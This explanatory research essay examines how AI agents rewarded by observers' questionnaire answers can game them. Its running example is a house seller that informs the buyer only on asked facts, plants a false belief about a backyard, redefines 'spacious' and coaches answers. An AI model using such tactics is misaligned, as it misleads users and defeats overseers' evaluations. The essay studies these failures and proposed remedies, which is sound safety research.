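# AI agents that optimize against the questions used to measure observers' beliefs

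## Scoring an agent by what observers say they believe

An AI agent can mislead a person with false statements, with true statements picked for their effect, or by staying silent on the point that matters. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report on a deceptive game character that used misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of cases. A check for false sentences would have missed nearly all of these cases. A researcher can instead ask a person what they believe after dealing with the agent, and score the agent by comparing the answers with the facts.

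An *observer* is the person whose beliefs the researcher measures, and a *simulated observer* is a language model that stands in for a human. The observer answers a *questionnaire*, and the researcher computes a number, the *belief score*, from the answers and the truth. The researcher can use this score to evaluate a finished agent or to train one. An agent trained on the score may learn, if it can predict the questions, to improve the observer's answers while the observer remains misinformed.

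### Why ask the observer

Starace and colleagues restate a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision or action, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the agent does not believe it. A belief score measures only the false belief and not the intent, so it penalizes an honest mistake as much as a lie. That may be acceptable to a designer who wants to forbid causing false beliefs, whether intended or not, but the designer then needs to know what the observer believes.

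In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the policy toward actions that brought higher reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the variant that developers use for chatbots, the reward comes from people's judgments about which behavior is better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when those people see only part of what the agent did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages of a failed installation. The user sees only the log. If the log shows nothing about a step, the user has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the step. A user who rarely suspects hiding will prefer that log to one full of errors, and training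 then favors hiding. Such training maximizes how good the observer believes the behavior is.

An obvious fix is to include a model of the observer's beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, and in three of them the agent learned the best policy where ordinary training had failed to. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred goals, provided the feedback would determine those goals if the model were exact. Sometimes the feedback leaves the goals ambiguous even with an exact model. The procedure also requires the probability that the observer assigns to every possible course of events, and these probabilities vary from person to person.

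*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces courses of events with features, the properties of a situation that a person cares about. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the trainers had known about this belief, they could have treated the praise as praise for grasping. But Lang and Forré concede that nobody can realistically model human beliefs precisely, since nobody has a list of the features that a given person uses. They propose looser models, flexible enough to represent anything the true model can, and leave empirical testing to others.

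Asking the observer avoids some of this guesswork, but the score then depends on which questions are asked and on what the observer is willing and able to report.

### From the agent's action to the score

The agent acts, usually by saying something, and the observer forms or revises a belief. The observer then answers a question, and the researcher turns the answer into a score. The designer cares about the belief, but the agent's reward depends on the score.

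The questions are often simple. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has participants rate a belief statement before and after talking to an AI assistant, on a scale from 0 ("Definitely False") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely True"). Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used a similar scale with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro instructed to push one side of a policy question, an investment choice or a choice between food supplements. Others read cards that favored the same side. The researchers then counted how many people had moved toward that side. This measured influence rather than accuracy, since there was no true answer to compare with. The researchers used the answers only for evaluation, so the model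 received no reward for them and had no chance to adapt to the questionnaire.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth, compares existing models on that measure, and then uses it as a reward in training. A company that evaluates twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the best belief score also optimizes against the questionnaire, though more weakly than training does.

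### A house with five features

In one task from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Five facts matter: the house is not big, it has a garage, the neighborhood is not quiet, there is a basement, and there is no backyard. In their experiments, a language model infers the buyer's beliefs from the conversation. Suppose instead that a researcher asks a human buyer afterward how likely it is that the house is big, that it has a garage, and that the neighborhood is quiet. The buyer's beliefs about these three things are the *asked beliefs*. Beliefs about the basement and the backyard are *unasked beliefs*, because they matter to the buyer but the questionnaire does not cover them. An AI seller that has learned to predict the three questions can score well in at least three ways without leaving the buyer well informed.

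The agent may **correct only the beliefs that the questions ask about**. Suppose a buyer starts at 50% on every feature of a house, and error is the squared difference between the buyer's probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). The seller tells the truth about size, garage and noise, which brings the buyer within five points of the truth on each and cuts the total error on these three from 0.75 to under 0.01. The seller never mentions the basement, and chats about summer evenings outdoors until the buyer is 90% sure of a backyard that doesn't exist. The total error on these two unasked features rises from 0.50 to 1.06, but the belief score doesn't include it. True statements can also make unasked beliefs less accurate when features are correlated. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly concludes that it has many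 bedrooms. They kept such correlations out of their experiments, partly because human annotators would have found the deception hard to judge.

*Answer influence* means changing what the observer reports without a matching change in what the observer believes. For example, the seller might remark that attentive buyers always mark the neighborhood as noisy. The buyer still thinks the street is probably quiet but reports only a 5% chance that it is, so as not to look careless, and is scored as well informed.

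In *wording exploitation*, the agent uses the known phrasing or format of a question to get a good answer from an observer who lacks the understanding the question was meant to test. For example, the seller explains that, as a formality, the street does not count as "quiet" under some municipal classification. When asked whether the neighborhood is quiet, the buyer sincerely answers no, but still expects to sleep with the windows open. If the questions always come in the same order, a cruder seller could have the buyer memorize "no, yes, no".

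These cases call for different remedies. A longer questionnaire would detect the imaginary backyard, but it would not help with a buyer who writes down whatever the seller suggested. Rephrasing the questions would expose the municipal formality, but they would still omit the basement.

### Goodhart's law and proper scoring rules

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its meaning once someone optimizes for it. A buyer's answers are a fair guide to what the buyer knows as long as nobody is trying to influence those answers. *Goodhart pressure* is this tendency as it applies to a particular measure, and it grows with the effort put into optimizing. Multitask incentive theory, which Wang and Huang (2026) apply to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, predicts more specifically that effort shifts away from whatever the evaluation leaves out, which here means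 the beliefs nobody asks about. The paper also distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent games an evaluation from within, from a regime in which it degrades the evaluation itself. Wang and Huang conjecture, but do not prove, that capable agents pass from the first regime to the second. An agent that neglects the backyard is gaming the evaluation from within, while one that coaches the buyer's answers comes closer to degrading the evaluation itself.

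Economists and forecasters have a standard tool for getting honest answers. A scoring rule pays a person according to the probability that he or she reported and what turned out to be true. The rule is *proper* if people expect to do best by reporting the probability that they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The squared error from the house example has this property. If the buyer believes with probability q that there is a garage and reports p, the expected error is

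q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. A buyer who is 60% sure expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Plain distance lacks this property: under it the same buyer expects 0.48 from the honest report and 0.40 from claiming certainty, so exaggeration pays.

The incentive, however, is the observer's. To isolate the agent's incentive, assume that every buyer answers honestly and that the seller's reward is the negative sum of the squared errors on the asked features. For size, garage and noise, the seller does best when the buyer's belief equals the truth, as the designer wanted. The buyer's belief about the backyard is not in the formula, so a seller rewarded only for the belief score would be indifferent to it. Sellers usually have another aim. Abdulhai and colleagues describe training that can combine a penalty for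 deception with a reward for success at the task, which here means getting the buyer to visit. For features the penalty does not cover, only the visit affects the reward, and a buyer who wants a backyard is more likely to visit if they believe there is one. Even when buyers answer all three questions honestly, the seller can therefore shift its persuasion to the other two features.

Paying the observer by a proper scoring rule does limit answer influence. A buyer who wants the money will not write 5% for a street that seems quiet unless they expect the researcher to mark that answer as correct. The municipal formality falls under this exception. An observer paid this way does best by honestly reporting how they expect the question to be settled, but a seller who knows the phrasing can try to influence that expectation alone. The guarantee also assumes that the observer cares more about the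 payment than about pleasing the seller or finishing quickly.

### Stated answers and acceptance

So far "belief" has meant something that an observer can state. Ward and colleagues use a behavioral definition from Starace and colleagues. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. It *accepts* the proposition if it acts as though certain of it. A buyer who calls the street noisy on the questionnaire but then bids the price of a house on a quiet street therefore accepts that the street is quiet. This definition misses some beliefs that a question can reveal. For example, a buyer who has no use for a basement will act the same whether or not he or she believes the house has one.

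In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, changes in what participants said they believed did not always come with changes in what they did. After the second rating, participants could act on their stated views by signing a petition, consulting an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus. In the health task, the conditions differed significantly in how many people strengthened or reversed their stated preference, but not in willingness to consult a health adviser or pay for a trial of the supplement. In the financial task, the monetary measure differed between conditions, but requests for advice did not. In the public policy task, there was an effect on petition signing but none on donations. The health answers may still have been sincere, since a modest change of mind may not be enough to make someone give up money.

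Timing adds to the doubt. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change with 1,035 participants, took its ratings right after the conversation, and it acknowledges that such ratings cannot separate a lasting change of attitude from "transient compliance". It also notes that people read a statement such as "AI can provide emotional support" in different ways, and suggests willingness to pay as a further measure. Acceptance is a better definition of what the designer wants to know, but it does not remove Goodhart pressure, because an agent in training can also learn to predict who will make a purchase or sign a petition.

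### Which parts of the arrangement the evidence covers

The complete setup has an agent that trains on a belief score, questions that the agent can predict, a human who answers them, and an independent check on what else that human believes. Little research combines all four, but the main bodies of evidence each include some of them.

| Kind of evidence | What it reproduces | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
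| Incentive theory | An agent that knows the measure and optimizes it | Observations of real agents or observers |
| Simulated listeners, and graders with known preferences | Training on a listener's beliefs, or a judge whose reactions the agent can predict | A human who answers; in the house task of Abdulhai and colleagues also unasked beliefs, since the score covers all five features |
| Tutors with simulated students | A reward that depends on answers given after the conversation | A human student; the test concerns skill more than belief about a situation |
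| Texts scored by a reader's answers | A direct link from a text to the answers it makes possible | Conversation, and the motives of a human who reports to a researcher |
| Systems trained on people's ratings | Real people and strong optimization | A comparison of beliefs with the truth, since people rate what they approve of |
| School tests and opinion surveys | Human answers, with teachers who anticipate the test or wording that shifts the reply | An AI agent; in surveys usually also anyone who optimizes the answers |

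## What theory predicts when the agent knows the questions

A teacher whose bonus depends on students' test scores has a reason to teach what the test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the dispute over such bonuses to introduce a theory of agents with several tasks. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and students' speaking and writing in favor of the basic skills on standardized exams. A bonus can do both, since it affects how much an agent works and how the agent divides that work among tasks. Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task, so they could not show how a bonus changes that division.

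Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a 1989 press report about a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own rating. Unlike drilling, giving students the answers raises their scores without teaching them even the tested skills.

In the model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the agent is indifferent to risk and still puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

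α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the first and second tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is derived from the agent's cost of effort and equals the effort the agent withdraws from the second task for each unit added to the first. If the tasks do not interact, the ratio is zero and the employer should set the bonus at the full value B₁. If each unit added to the first task is taken from the second, and both are equally valuable, the employer should pay no bonus. If work on the first task makes the second easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁.

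A second result concerns a contractor remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor ignores the unmeasured qualities. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a contractor on a fixed wage does a certain amount and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to punctuality, so a fixed wage is best.

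*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to the rewards of AI systems. A designer can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed but only unreliably for cooperating with other drivers, and may have to weaken the speed reward for the cooperation reward to have any effect. Sometimes it may be better to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. In the house example, that would mean using the belief score to evaluate the AI seller but not to train it.

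The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the contractor is somewhat willing to do good work without a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents bring their own preferences to a job, while an AI system's goal comes from its stated reward. If the designer removes the belief score from the seller's reward, leaving only a reward for visits, the buyer gains nothing from the change.

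### Weights on asked and unasked beliefs

Wang and Huang include this willingness as a number in their model of AI agents. Their paper is a preprint from March 2026, and it contains proofs but no experiments. The main result rests on four assumptions:

- The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, at least two.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
- The agent's behavior responds to the evaluation.
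- The agent has a limited budget of effort.

In the house example, each dimension is the accuracy of one of the buyer's beliefs, and the K covered dimensions are those for the beliefs the questions ask about. The budget may be computation, but in a conversation it is more likely the number of sentences the buyer will listen to.

The designer attaches a true weight wᵢ to each dimension, and the evaluation attaches a reward weight rᵢ to each dimension that it covers. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it used a mixture of the two:

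- for an asked belief, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unasked belief, (1 − λ)wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's real goal. A researcher could estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without the evaluation. The model also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of effort on a dimension improves it less than the previous one.

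Proposition 1 states that such an agent divides its effort differently from the way the designer would, that it spends too little on the dimensions outside the evaluation, and that the designer ends up with less total value than the same budget could have produced. (If the best plan gives some dimension no effort at all, "too little" weakens to "no more than the designer wants".)

The proof compares the agent's plan with the designer's. Under the best plan for any set of weights, moving a little effort from one dimension to another gains nothing, so weight times marginal return is the same for every dimension. The agent's weight on an unasked belief is 1 − λ times the designer's, and on an asked belief it is a larger multiple. Suppose the agent spent at least as much effort on an unasked belief as the designer wants. The marginal return there would be no higher than in the designer's plan.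 To keep the products equal, the asked beliefs would need lower marginal returns than in the designer's plan, and therefore more effort. No dimension would receive less effort than the designer wants and some would receive more, which is impossible with the same budget. The agent therefore spends less on each unasked belief than the designer wants.

Wang and Huang claim more than this argument establishes. Their second assumption lets the evaluation reduce N dimensions to fewer in any way, and they treat a single overall score as the case that loses the most information. But their weights describe an evaluation that leaves some dimensions out. A researcher who asks about all five features of a house and adds up the results also reduces five dimensions to one number. If the sum uses the right weights, an agent that maximizes it does exactly what the designer wants. The distortion comes from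 omitting beliefs or weighting them wrongly, not from adding up the answers.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose the five facts about the house are equally important, the buyer's accuracy on each equals the square root of the effort the seller spends on it, and the seller has ten units of effort. The designer would want two units spent on each fact, for a total accuracy of 5 × √2 = 7.07. Now suppose the questionnaire covers only size and garage. With two units on each fact, the score is 2 × √2 = 2.83. If only the score counts, the seller spends five units on each of these two and nothing on the rest. The score rises to 2 × √5 = 4.47, but total accuracy falls from 7.07 to 4.47 because the buyer learns nothing about noise, basement or backyard.

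The table adds two intermediate cases, with every true weight and reward weight equal to 1.

| What drives the seller | Effort on each asked fact | Effort on each unasked fact | Score | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true goal (λ = 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
| Half the weight on the true goal (λ = 0.5) | 3.64 | 0.91 | 3.81 | 6.67 |
| A tenth of the weight on the true goal (λ = 0.9) | 4.93 | 0.05 | 4.44 | 5.10 |
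| Only the score (λ = 1) | 5.00 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The score rises down the table as total accuracy falls, so a researcher who saw only the scores would prefer the worst seller. In this example, a seller with moderate concern for the real goal (λ = 0.5) achieves a total only 6% below the best possible, even though each unasked fact gets a quarter of the effort that an asked one does. The loss is small because the first bit of effort on a neglected fact adds a lot of accuracy.

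Adding questions also raises the total. If only the score counts, the total is the square root of ten times the number of questions, or 5.48 with three questions, 6.32 with four and 7.07 with five. Wang and Huang argue that wider coverage and greater concern for the true goal reinforce each other, and that concern helps most when coverage is poor. The example supports the second claim. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 1.57 to the total with two questions and 0.43 with four.

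The example contradicts another of the preprint's corollaries, that an agent puts less than the designer wants into a covered dimension whenever the reward weight is below the true weight. With λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 0.8, the seller puts 3.4 units into each asked fact, rather than the two the designer wants, because the unasked facts have lost even more weight. The agent's allocation depends on how each weight compares with the others. Proposition 1 does not depend on this corollary, but the mistake is a reason to treat the preprint's finer predictions with caution.

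The square root grows without limit, but a buyer who is already certain that there is a garage can't become more certain. Suppose that two units are enough to settle any fact. A seller preparing for two questions then needs only four units for them. If it cares at all about the true goal, it spends the other six on the three unasked facts, and the distortion disappears. On this reasoning, Goodhart pressure is worst when the conversation is short compared with what the questionnaire demands. If the seller also wants the buyer to visit, however, it can use the six spare units for persuasion.

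Wang and Huang expect coverage to get worse for agents that use tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another, since the output of one tool may be wrong for the next. If every pair does, an agent with 20 tools has 20 + 190 = 210 dimensions, and ten questions would cover less than 5% of them. As the number of tools grows, the covered share tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number. But counting dimensions reveals little about how much value lies in each, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter to the user.

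### Facts that inform the buyer about other facts

The model assumes that the accuracy of each belief depends only on the effort spent on that belief. This describes beliefs poorly, because people infer some beliefs from others. If a seller says that the garage takes up all the land behind the house, the buyer also learns that there is no backyard.

Suppose each unit of effort on the garage counts as much toward the buyer's accuracy about the backyard as about the garage, and the questions still cover only size and garage. A seller who cares only about the score still puts five units of effort into each of those two, but the buyer is now well informed about three facts, so the total rises from 4.47 to 3 × √5 = 6.71. The best possible total also rises, to 8.37, because the designer would now want extra effort on the garage. The seller reaches 80% of the best total, compared with 63% when the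 facts were separate.

Wang and Huang briefly discuss correlation between dimensions and conclude that it weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some uncovered dimension is not perfectly correlated with the covered ones. This matches the example, where noise and basement still get nothing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, correlation corresponds to the case where teaching one subject makes the other easier, so the designer should reward the belief score more strongly.

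But inference can also make beliefs that the questionnaire doesn't cover less accurate, as with the buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. If the questionnaire covers bathrooms, a seller trying to raise its score will stress them, and the more it does so, the more the buyer will overestimate the number of bedrooms. This cannot happen in Wang and Huang's model, where effort on one dimension never harms another. Whether a short questionnaire is adequate therefore depends on what people infer from the facts it covers, and a designer would have to measure beliefs outside the questionnaire to find out.

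### When neglect turns into harm

An agent that only neglects the unasked facts leaves the buyer as ignorant of them as before. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies agents that can do worse. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their true utility is continuous and increasing in all of them. The agent's reward, called the proxy, depends on only J of these attributes and is continuous and increasing in each. A constraint function, also continuous and increasing in every attribute, limits which states are possible, so lowering one attribute frees resources for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value.

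If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute outside the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower one of these attributes slightly, use the freed resources on a rewarded one, and score higher.

That outcome need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. The condition is that for every level of utility u, however low, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, then for any u, any proxy of this kind and any attribute it omits, optimization eventually drives utility down to u or below, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The guarantee fails if any of these sets is not compact.

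The reason is that, by compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u. From that state, if the floor allows it, the agent can raise the proxy further by lowering the omitted attribute slightly and raising a rewarded one. The new state must have utility below u, because its proxy value is higher than that of any state with utility of at least u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy must therefore eventually fall below u and stay there.

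In a small example that satisfies the conditions, a is a rewarded attribute, b is an omitted one, their sum is at most zero, and utility is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, so each attribute matters more the scarcer it is. The agent starts at a = −2 and b = 2, where utility is −7.5. As it raises a at the expense of b, utility first improves, reaching −2 when both are zero, then falls to −20 at a = 3 and b = −3 and to −148 at a = 5 and b = −5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall in a model of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two the designers reward, the users eventually end up worse off than at the start, so early gains are not evidence that further training is safe.

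A questionnaire about a house only partly meets these conditions. Squared error on a belief is never more than 1, so the buyer's total error cannot grow without limit, and the floor cannot be "low enough" for every u. Large losses have to come from what the buyer does because of a false belief, for instance if the questionnaire doesn't ask whether the foundation is sound. These losses are also finite, but they can be far larger than a slightly better score on the garage would justify.

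The constraint is the bigger obstacle. In the model, making an omitted attribute worse always frees resources. The seller saves some sentences by not mentioning the backyard, but has to use sentences to persuade the buyer of a backyard that doesn't exist. The theorem therefore supports a prediction that the agent will neglect the unasked beliefs, but the agent would still need a further motive, such as the reward for visits, to actively deceive. Side effects like the imaginary bedrooms are an exception, because the same sentences create both the true belief and the false one.

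### Replacing the questions and protecting the rest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies, additionally assuming that utility and the constraint are smooth, utility is concave and the constraint is convex. One remedy requires the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer then rewards true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those values, so any increase in the reward is an equal increase in true utility. The seller would be rewarded only for improving the buyer's beliefs about the size and garage, and would have to leave all the buyer's other beliefs unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Fixing the unasked beliefs also gives up the useful spillover from the garage to the backyard.

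The other remedy is to update the reward at regular intervals. This gives no protection against an arbitrary agent, which may sacrifice a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. The person can guarantee no better than zero gain, by switching the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps increase the reward. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from raising it a little, divided by the resources this uses. If the reward covers the J most sensitive attributes, then near the current state any change that increases the reward also increases utility. The designer has to update the rewarded attributes before the agent moves too far from that state, and the agent must not obstruct the update. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive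 attributes are equally sensitive.

In the house example, the most sensitive facts are those the buyer knows least about. Suppose the researcher asks about two facts at a time over five rounds, with two of the ten units of effort available in each round. The researcher asks first about size and garage, then noise and basement, backyard and size, garage and noise, and finally basement and backyard. A seller that works only for the current questions divides each round's two units so that the two current facts have received equal total effort so far. After five rounds, every fact has received between 1.5 and 2.25 units. The total is 7.05, just short of the best possible 7.07.

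Changing the questions between rounds works if the seller's achievements accumulate, as they do with a single buyer who remembers earlier rounds. Training is different because each conversation starts with a new buyer. If the designer trains the seller on size and garage this month and on noise and basement the next, the seller may shift its effort to the new questions, and next month's buyers will know less about the garage. In theory, the process still converges to the best possible state if the seller also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the reward at each step covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, but this requires the assumptions of both remedies. These results apply when the seller knows the questions in each round; random or secret questions would limit what it knows.

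### What the buyer takes "spacious" to mean

None of these results covers what the Greenville teacher did. In Wang and Huang's main model, every dimension has a positive true weight, so an agent can put effort into the wrong dimension but never into a worthless one. An agent that knows the questions may also influence the answers directly, and a causal diagram shows where it can do so.

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyze such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. The nodes stand for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables, and the arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. In one example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to use only the direct route.

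The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on opinions if the expected number of clicks would change when the user sees the chosen posts but holds the opinions that some other posts would have produced. Such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through opinions to the reward. Whether the incentive actually exists, and how strong it is, depends on the quantitative relationships that the arrows represent.

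For the seller and the buyer, the diagram contains at least three paths:

- seller's words → belief about the house → answer → score
- seller's words → understanding of the question → answer → score
- seller's words → willingness to report the belief → answer → score

The designer wants the seller to use the first. The second leads to wording exploitation. The third leads to the plainest form of answer influence, such as when the seller hints at what attentive buyers write. All three satisfy the criterion, so the seller may have an incentive to use any of them.

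Suppose a researcher asks a buyer, "Is the house spacious?" The researcher counts a house as spacious above 100 square meters, and this one has 85, so the correct answer is no. The buyer thinks any area between 90 and 140 square meters is equally likely. If the buyer also takes "spacious" to mean more than 100 square meters, they give an 80% chance that the house is spacious, and the squared error is 0.64. The seller can bring the buyer's answer to 0%, and the error to zero, by stating the true area. The seller can get the same result by saying that local people call a house spacious only above 140 square meters. The buyer then sincerely answers 0% but still expects the house to have about 115 square meters, 30 more than it does.

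If the seller's reward is the belief score alone, these two approaches tie, and which one training finds may depend on which is easier to learn. A reward for visits breaks the tie. If the buyer visits with probability 0.6 when expecting 115 square meters and 0.3 when expecting 85, the seller does better by changing the meaning of the word. Raising the penalty for wrong answers does not help, because the error is zero in both cases. A stronger penalty can make matters worse, because a seller that would have accepted some error to get the visit now has a reason to look for a way to get the visit without the error. So an agent gains from changing answers directly when the correct belief would reduce its reward elsewhere, or when the belief is harder to change than the answer.

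The second condition can be added to the effort model as a sixth activity, coaching the buyer's answers, which adds the square root of the seller's effort to the score and nothing to the buyer's knowledge. With two asked facts and only the score to work for, the seller divides its ten units equally among size, garage and coaching. The score rises from 4.47 to 5.48, and the buyer's total accuracy falls from 4.47 to 3.65. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their theory can include an agent who manipulates the measure at some cost. The employer should then set the bonus to balance the waste from manipulation against the real work the bonus encourages.

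Wang and Huang conjecture that agents start to degrade their own evaluation above a capability threshold. Below it, they expect the agent to put all its resources into production, because the first units of real work are extremely valuable. Above it, real work has diminishing returns and manipulation becomes worthwhile. The coaching example has no such threshold, because the first unit of coaching is as valuable as the first unit of teaching, so the seller coaches however few resources it has. The difference comes from assumptions about how much effort manipulation takes, which Wang and Huang leave open. Their conjecture is also about making work harder to evaluate, which is not quite the same as coaching. For questionnaires, it seems more realistic to assume that manipulation takes little effort, since a remark about what people call "spacious" takes one sentence. Evidence that small changes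 of wording can shift survey answers also supports this assumption.

A learning system will not necessarily find a path that appears in a diagram, but one did in a simulation by Evans and colleagues, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes. Their recommendation system was rewarded for successful recommendations to simulated users. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that later ones suited to polarized users would succeed more reliably. The simulation is evidence that ordinary training can find an indirect route through a person's state of mind, but it does not show how easily a seller would discover that a word is ambiguous.

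*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the unwanted path from the agent's objective. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it, and suggests a person's political beliefs as an example. The agent's reward then counts only effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. A recommendation system could treat all of a user's opinions as delicate. A seller whose job is to inform the buyer cannot treat the buyer's beliefs about the house this way, because removing the path through those beliefs would leave it no reason to inform the buyer. For this seller, the delicate part is the buyer's understanding of the question and willingness to answer honestly.

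In the example, the researcher would score the answer the buyer would give if they kept their beliefs from the actual conversation but understood "spacious" as they would after a neutral one. A buyer who still expects between 90 and 140 square meters again gives an 80% chance, for an error of 0.64. The seller gains nothing from the remark about local usage, while the seller who stated the area keeps an error of zero.

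To apply this method, the researcher has to know what the buyer would have answered under a combination of influences that never occurred. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot determine such quantities, except for effects within a single time step, so the researcher needs a trustworthy causal model of the buyer for any conversation longer than that. Even without an incentive to shift the meaning of a word, the seller may still do so as a by-product of something else, and the method is safe only if such unintended shifts are usually harmless. It is also difficult to separate informing the buyer from changing what the buyer means by a word. If the seller truthfully says that most houses on the street have 140 square meters, the buyer learns about the neighborhood and, from the same sentence, adopts a new standard for "spacious".

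## What theory says about the proposed countermeasures

### Drawing the questions after the conversation

A seller that knows the questions can prepare for them, so the most direct remedy is to choose them only after the conversation has ended. Suppose the researcher lists all five facts about the house and draws two at random, with every pair equally likely. Each fact appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so the buyer's accuracy on it enters the score with probability 0.4. With accuracies a₁ to a₅, the expected score is

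0.4 · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅),

which is 40% of the true total. Anything that raises one raises the other. In the example with ten units of effort, the seller now does best by spending two units on each fact, and total accuracy rises from 4.47 to 7.07, although each buyer still answers only two questions. Under the regular updates of the reward that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze, the seller can ignore the basement until its turn comes. With random draws the basement can come up in any conversation.

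If some facts matter more than others, the researcher can multiply the score on each answer by the fact's importance and divide it by the probability of asking about that fact. The expected score then equals the total score across all the facts, weighted by importance.

Random questions make the score of a single conversation noisy. A seller that explains only four of the five facts still earns a perfect score from 60% of its buyers, because six of the ten possible pairs of questions don't cover the missing fact. Training averages over many conversations, so the noise mostly just slows it down. But a researcher who compares two trained sellers on a few dozen buyers may pick the wrong one.

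The proportionality holds only for facts on the list. If the researcher never thought to list the foundation, its chance of coming up is zero, and the seller has no more reason to mention it than before.

Random questions can also make coaching more attractive. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that coaching adds the square root of the effort spent on it to the score, and that it works for any question, for instance because the seller gives buyers a number to call for help with the form. Coaching then counts in full, while each fact has a weight of only 0.4. The seller spends 5.6 of its ten units on coaching and 0.9 on each fact, and total accuracy is 4.71. When the seller knew the two questions and could coach, accuracy was lower, at 3.65, but the seller spent only 3.3 units on coaching. Random questions don't make coaching tied to a single question more attractive, such as the remark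 about what local people call spacious, because that question also comes up only 40% of the time.

### When announced questions do better

Drawing the questions at random spreads the same reward over more facts, which weakens the incentive for each one. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares the problem with deterring speeding. If the police have few patrol cars and hide them, drivers face a small chance of a fine everywhere, which may be enough to slow traffic on the whole road or too little to slow it anywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down only there. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where the desired behavior is hard for people. For students who find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test requires, while abler students do better under a vaguer standard.

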